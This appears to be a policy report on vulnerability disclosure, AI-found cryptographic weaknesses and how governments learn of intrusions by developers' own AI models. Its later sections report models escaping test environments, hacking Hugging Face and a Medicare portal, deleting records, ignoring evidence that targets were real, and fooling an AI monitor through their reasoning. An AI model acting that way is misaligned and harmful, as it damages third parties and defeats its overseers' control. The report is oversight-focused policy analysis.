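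CISA published similar advice the same day, with links to guidance from agencies in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Five days later, on the evening of 26 October, it added both flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue and gave federal civilian agencies until 29 October to patch them (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*).

CISA wouldn't say what exploitation it had seen. A spokesperson pointed Greig to the catalogue's rules, which count failed attempts as exploitation. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Two PHP2Shell Flaws Enabling Remote Code Execution* (2026), the confirmation of active exploitation came from tests on decoy servers with one particular setup. Readers who saw that CISA had "confirmed active exploitation" could easily have thought that attackers were taking over real websites.

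CISA's timing looks slow under the same broad definition. Amazon's account of the 17 October attempt was public by 22 October, and a failed attempt would have been enough under the rules, so CISA could apparently have set the legal deadline four days earlier. Perhaps it wanted to verify Amazon's evidence first, which would be reasonable, especially as the security companies Sophos and Palo Alto Networks both announced successful exploitation that week and then withdrew the claim.

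By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported much the same a day later, though the number of successful attacks was still unclear.

A better explanation for this than patching is that the flaws were hard to use. Experts had no working public exploit for most of the week, and it was Sunday 25 October before several of them found ways to exploit the flaws. The most valuable targets had probably patched or gone offline by then. Patching can't be the whole explanation because the security company Censys counted 42 million PHP services on the internet, and owners had patched just over 10 million of them by about 27 October. Even if Censys missed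 many patched machines, attackers still had millions of targets.

Irei asks whether the episode was a real emergency or "mass hysteria", and Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, notes that the security community faced growing scrutiny because the threat was slow to appear. Taking a site offline on 20 or 21 October looks sensible given what people knew. The flaws could give a stranger control of the server, the patch was hours away, and exploits were rumoured to be circulating. A few hours of lost service is a minor problem for most websites, though not for a hospital's booking system.

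The case is weaker evidence of how well disclosure will cope with AI in general, because there were only two flaws and the PHP team patched them quickly. The coordination failed to keep the flaws secret, which can also happen with flaws that people find by hand. A harder test would be fifty such flaws in the same month, each in a different program, with some of the programs having no active maintainer. Old versions of PHP are already a small example of this. Experts told Greig's publication and others that millions of sites run versions so old that their owners probably can't update them, and a deadline won't change that.

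### Agencies that also exploit flaws

When the NSA tells people to patch PHP, its advice goes against the interests of its own hackers. They can use an unpatched flaw to read a foreign government's messages, while the agency's defenders want everyone to patch it. Both sides may learn about the flaw on the same day. GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, has the same conflict of interest.

When an agency keeps a software flaw secret, knowledge of it can still leak. In 2017 unknown people published a set of hacking tools stolen from the NSA, including one that exploited a flaw in Windows. *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used that tool for more than five years before it told Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft released a patch in March. In May the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world through the flaw. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, where many computers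 lacked the patch.

The American and British governments each have a procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose. The White House published the charter for the American one, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in 2017, and GCHQ described the British one, the Equities Process, in 2018.

| | United States (2017 charter) | United Kingdom (2018 description) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | A board from about ten departments and agencies, with the NSA as its secretariat | A GCHQ board, normally with a chair from the NCSC |
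| Starting point | Disclosure is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases | Disclose unless there is a good reason to keep the flaw |
| Hard cases | An agency can appeal to the National Security Council | A committee under the head of the NCSC, then the director of GCHQ and the foreign secretary |
| Review of flaws kept | Every year | At least every year |
| Main exceptions | Agreements with partners, and sensitive operations | Flaws that partners have shared, unsupported software, and products that are insecure by design |

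In both countries, officials weigh how useful the flaw is for intelligence against how many people at home use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much harm they could do with it. The American board includes departments such as Commerce and Treasury, which have little use for spying tools but care whether businesses are safe. Britain leaves more of the decision to GCHQ. Defenders still have a strong voice through the NCSC, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, an independent judge, oversees the process.

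Outsiders can hardly check the results. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the US government, in its first public report on the American process, said it had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year. The government did not say how many it kept. The exceptions for partners are also worrying because an agency that buys a flaw from a company or gets it from an ally may be able to avoid the normal procedure.

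### How AI changes the decision to keep a flaw

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on nobody else finding it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND, 2017) studied about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7 per cent of a stockpile each year. At that rate, somebody else would know about 16 per cent of the flaws after three years. If AI raised the rate to a hypothetical 50 per cent a year, the three-year figure would be 88 per cent.

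Nobody has measured how often separate searchers now find the same flaw, but the rate has almost certainly gone up, because many people can search the same programs with the same few models. Open models also trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, according to one estimate by the AI Security Institute, so anyone may be able to find a flaw next year that only a closed model can find today. An agency that keeps such a flaw secret can use it for a few months but exposes its own citizens to a growing risk, so it should disclose flaws more often than it did in 2017.

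If new flaws are easy to find, an agency loses less by disclosing one. An intelligence officer might still argue that the agency has to keep more flaws secret, because each will stay usable for less time.

The disclosure procedures may not be able to handle so many flaws. A board that can discuss each of the 39 flaws it discloses in a year can't do the same for a thousand, and CISA's search of federal code is likely to turn up flaws in commercial and open-source components as well as in the government's own programs. The simplest solution is to disclose each flaw automatically unless an agency objects within a few days and explains why.

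Under the June executive order, the NSA can get a new model up to 30 days before the developer's trusted partners do. It could use that time to warn software makers about flaws the model finds, or to collect the flaws for its own use. The public can't tell which, because the administration has kept the framework secret. There is no evidence that the NSA has misused its early access, but the agency would be easier to trust if a published rule required it to report any flaws found during this period straight to the software makers.

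### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In early December the labs brought the US government a harder problem, which concerned mathematics rather than faulty code. Anthropic said that a mathematical finding raised questions about some forms of "post-quantum" encryption, iTnews reported. Encryption depends on calculations that nobody knows how to reverse quickly, but future quantum computers could reverse some of those used today. Governments have therefore been moving to post-quantum methods, which should resist such computers, and the NCSC has told British organisations to complete the move by 2035.

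Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses they had found. US agencies issued a public notice, which *The Record* covered on 2 December. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* says *The New York Times* then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

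The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December said that the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The companies did not announce a pause, and they said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Ordinary coordinated disclosure doesn't suit a flaw in an encryption method. There may be no single maker to tell, since thousands of products can use the same method, and replacing it takes years, far longer than a ninety-day disclosure deadline allows. A patch also can't protect old messages that someone has recorded in encrypted form, because that person can read them once the method fails. It is therefore important to warn people early, even if the warning leaves out how the attack works.

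The NSA had a legitimate reason to ask for a pause, because more research might produce an attack on encryption that banks, hospitals and the US government rely on before a replacement was ready. But part of the NSA's job is to break other countries' encryption, and under its reported proposal it would have learned of each new weakness before almost anyone else. Outsiders could not tell from the request whether the agency wanted to protect the public or to keep a new way of reading foreign messages. The same request from CISA or NIST would have raised much less suspicion.

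*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues against slowing the research. Goldwasser wants researchers to disclose dangerous results carefully, but says nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If American companies stop looking, someone else may find the same weakness and keep quiet about it.

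Her argument is stronger for cryptography than for ordinary software flaws. A pause helps only if defenders can use the time, and six months is just 5 per cent of a ten-year replacement programme. The pause would also delay the research that shows which methods are safe to move to. Organisations are choosing their new encryption now, and would much rather learn of a weakness before they install it.

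A short delay in publishing the details of a particular attack is different, and is compatible with Goldwasser's support for careful disclosure. The companies' approach is fairly close to this. Its main drawback is that outside cryptographers can't check a restricted finding or help to design around it if they can't see it. The companies should therefore share the details with independent experts and allied agencies such as the NCSC, which has to keep its own encryption advice correct, as well as with the US government.

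### The unexplained seeds

The NSA's reputation in cryptography makes its requests harder to accept. In the 1990s it supplied the starting numbers, or "seeds", for a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use for encryption and digital signatures. The curves became part of a US standard in 2000 and are now used across the internet. The agency never explained where the seeds came from, and some people suspected it had chosen them to produce curves with a secret weakness, or backdoor.

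That suspicion was reasonable. In 2013, leaked documents led many cryptographers to conclude that the NSA had put a backdoor into a different standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST told people to stop using it and withdrew it the following year.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its internal models had taken less than half an hour to work out where the curves' seeds came from. People had spent years trying versions of a joke phrase that an NSA employee was said to have used. The model found instead that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator whose starting value was taken from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a reward for the answer, reproduced the result.

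A backdoor in these curves is now much less plausible, because the NSA does not seem to have picked the seeds for any special property. If it didn't, the seeds were harmless, and a short note in 2000 on how it generated them would have prevented a quarter of a century of distrust.

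## When a developer's own model breaks into real systems

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies had not meant the models to attack these targets. Most of the known cases happened while a company was testing how well a model could hack, but at least one happened while a model was researching medical spending.

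A developer whose own model breaks into a real system is both the cause of the break-in and the main witness to it, because it holds the record of what the model did and the victim has often noticed nothing. Its interests therefore differ from the agency's, unlike when a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital and the developer can help by handing over the criminal's account records. The agency also needs the developer's goodwill, since it relies on voluntary briefings and early access to learn about new models. It may worry that pressing hard for answers will end that access, but if it doesn't press, it has to accept the company's account of its own mistake.

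A developer can keep a step-by-step record of everything its model did, which can give the agency far more evidence than investigators usually get from a hacker.

### The summer's cases

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, detected and contained an AI agent that had got into its systems. It reported the attack before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agent breach highlights cyber risk from advanced models*. OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI had been running GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. It is unclear when CISA or any other agency first heard about the attack, but an agency that relied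 on OpenAI's disclosure would have heard after Hugging Face did.

OpenAI published a 37-page report in August. It also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the week of the attack, 7 to 13 July. According to CyberScoop, the behaviour that led to the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. The best evidence on whether OpenAI should have anticipated the attack is therefore its own report.

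OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began the search on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day, told the affected organisations on 27 July and went public on 30 July. The testing company Irregular had built the tests, and a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed left them connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation and ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

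One model got into a company's production database. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. That model then entered a security company's systems. The third compromised a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. In its July account, Anthropic says it told Irregular, the victims and the operators of the software repository, but it does not mention any cyber agency.

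In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and found no other case as serious. In July Anthropic had said that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. In September it withdrew part of that explanation, saying that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

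Anthropic also later reported more serious damage. In July it said the model in the database case had taken credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but an agency that closed its investigation in July would have recorded the wrong cause and underestimated the harm.

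In another case, the government learned of the incident before the developer did. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Government testers can therefore cause these incidents as well as investigate them.

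Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, lists Google and Meta among the other companies whose models escaped test environments and hacked real organisations. It is unclear when any agency learned of those two cases. Johnson also reports that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. This is a guess about undetected events, so it could be far too high or too low.

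### Ninety-two days in Australia

The best record of how a government learns of such a breach comes from Australia, where ministers released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved some non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information.

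OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who coordinates the government's response to major incidents, learned of it nine days after the email.

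The prime minister's office learned of the break-in about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice and record the incident and another 29 to tell anyone in the Australian government. The government took the remaining 9 days to pass the news up.

| Intrusion | When it happened | Who discovered it | When the victim knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face | Before OpenAI's disclosure |
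| Three Claude incidents | From April | Anthropic, by 24 July | From 27 July |
| Fourth Claude incident | January | Anthropic, in August | By September |
| OpenAI agent at Services Australia | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 11 September |

Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may have been affected, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Meanwhile, government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October and described new internal controls.

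The government also ordered a review, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) ran with the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government, which had tested its procedures against malicious hackers but had not designed them to recognise an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond one faulty website.

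### Guidance, plans and promised laws

In October, CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre issued joint guidance on securing test environments. Johnson calls it the federal government's most detailed advice on the subject. In general terms, it recommends that companies put stronger technical barriers around tests, monitor them with separate tools, bring in independent auditors and decide beforehand when to shut a test down. It also recommends that senior executives take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

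The agencies warn companies not to rely only on other AI systems to watch a model under test. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies now do almost exactly that because they have so many records to check. For example, the first stage of Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which would take one person about 85 working years to read at a minute each. But one kind of AI monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the incident with the malicious package, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably caught such behaviour in its tests.

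Independent auditors would help, but a company can limit what they see. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows broader access than OpenAI gave for the Hugging Face review, which it limited to a week. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and METR needs Anthropic's consent to extend it. An agency with legal powers wouldn't have to negotiate such terms, but the American guidance is voluntary.

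Britain announced its plans on 12 October, alongside the results of its vulnerability pilots. The NCSC and AISI are working out how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office expects such incidents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Officials are also looking at how to identify and report near misses, and whether to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules against AI systems that evade human oversight. The government left the details to discuss later with parliamentarians, technical experts and operators.

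The bill may be poorly suited to this because it mainly regulates the companies that run essential services and their IT suppliers. Victims can't report break-ins they haven't noticed, and neither Services Australia nor the first two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed theirs. A reporting duty on victims alone would have uncovered the Hugging Face attack but probably not the others.

Australia has gone further towards regulating developers. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, and it later published the review. It plans a new AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to notify it "rapidly" of incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The plan for incident reporting goes beyond the review, which only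 asked the government to "consider" a compulsory duty with a deadline. The legislation is due in 2027.

The review also recommends exchanging staff with AI companies and encouraging them to set up research in Australia, partly to gain leverage over them. A company with local offices and staff is easier to regulate, but a government that has worked hard to attract one may be reluctant to fine it.

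### What a reporting duty would have to settle

A law needs to define what counts as an incident. A simple definition would be a model getting into somebody else's system without permission while the developer or a contractor is running it. That covers all the cases in the table, though a customer's agent that breaks in while doing an innocent task would need a separate rule. The Medicare case rules out two obvious alternatives. A threshold based on serious harm might have excused OpenAI from reporting, since Albanese called the direct effects "minor". A rule for hacking tests would have missed the case because the agent was doing research.

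The definition also can't be too broad. If developers had to report every sign that a test had reached the internet, Anthropic might have filed millions of reports to disclose four incidents.

Whoever runs the model should have to report, because they have the records. In the Medicare case, OpenAI clearly ran it. Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that Irregular had built, and in the August case AISI ran the model itself. The law could require both the developer and the outside tester to report, since an agency can easily merge two reports of the same incident. Government testers should have the same duty.

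The report also has to reach somebody who can act on it. OpenAI contacted the right organisation, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says it did so in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. A better rule would have the developer tell both the victim and a staffed contact point at the victim country's national cyber agency. The agency could also help to find victims, which would have been useful to Anthropic when it couldn't reach the third organisation. If OpenAI's only duty to report had been under American law, it might have told CISA about the Medicare portal and left Australia waiting for CISA to pass the message on.

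Australia already has a model for the deadline. Larger businesses and some operators of critical infrastructure must report a ransomware payment within 72 hours of making it or learning of it, according to the consultancy Protiviti (2026). The reports go to the Department of Home Affairs and the Australian Signals Directorate. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour limit would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it did. The limit is realistic, since Anthropic told its first victims three days after finding the incidents.

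But the deadline can run only from when the developer learns of an incident, so it would not have shortened the first 54 days. Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months. A useful law would also require developers to monitor their models and search their records regularly. It should require the basic facts first and an explanation later, because Anthropic's first explanation, which it published within a week of finding the incidents, turned out to be wrong.

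Before the OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If a monitor had stopped the agent then, there would have been no break-in to report, but a cyber agency would still want to know about the attempt because OpenAI's controls would have had the same fault. Near misses like this are less urgent than break-ins, and there may be a great many of them, so a regular summary would probably do. Anything another organisation must act on quickly, such as a newly discovered flaw in its software, should still go to it at once.

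### Would compulsion make companies less open?

If every incident report brings a penalty, developers have a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic chose to search 481 million transcripts, and every incident it found damaged its reputation. A rival that didn't search would have had nothing to disclose. Developers have even more reason not to look if prosecutors can use their reports as evidence. The Australian review suggests considering a new offence for developers that fail to take "reasonable steps" to prevent harm by their models, and a company that fears such a charge may have its lawyers write the report to limit what it admits.

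Penalties might also discourage the tests that cyber agencies rely on, which are run with a model's safeguards off. A company might decide that an easier test, with the safeguards on, carries less legal risk. That would be a bad outcome, because the tests would become less informative as the models became more dangerous.

These worries are a stronger argument against punishing incidents than against requiring reports. The law can penalise only late reports, missing records and failure to look for incidents. The "reasonable steps" wording could help if courts treated good monitoring and a prompt report as evidence that a company had taken such steps. The Australian review also recommends exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses, modelled on the country's "Limited Use" rules. Those rules restrict how the Australian Signals Directorate can use or share what a company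 tells it about a cyber incident, so that a request for help isn't used to build a regulatory case against the company. The company remains liable for what it did, and regulators can still investigate by other means.

Voluntary disclosure has worked unevenly. Anthropic told its first victims within days, whereas OpenAI waited at least four weeks to tell Services Australia. A law requiring disclosure would have made the most difference in OpenAI's case. Outside scrutiny helped Anthropic find a fourth incident, because it came across the relevant records while collecting transcripts for METR. A company may therefore search its files more thoroughly when it expects someone else to check them.

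The best arrangement is probably to require developers to report any confirmed break-in, and to give them strong protection when they report near misses. Agencies should publish summaries of what they learn, removing victims' names where necessary. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had gone public, and a confidential system might not prompt other developers to act in the same way.

Enforcing the rule will be harder than drafting it. Bot Mutiny reports that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argued for making the heads of AI companies criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt. But a regulator first has to discover that a company has hidden something, which takes people who can search enormous sets of records and understand what a model was doing. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government where it would find such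 people.
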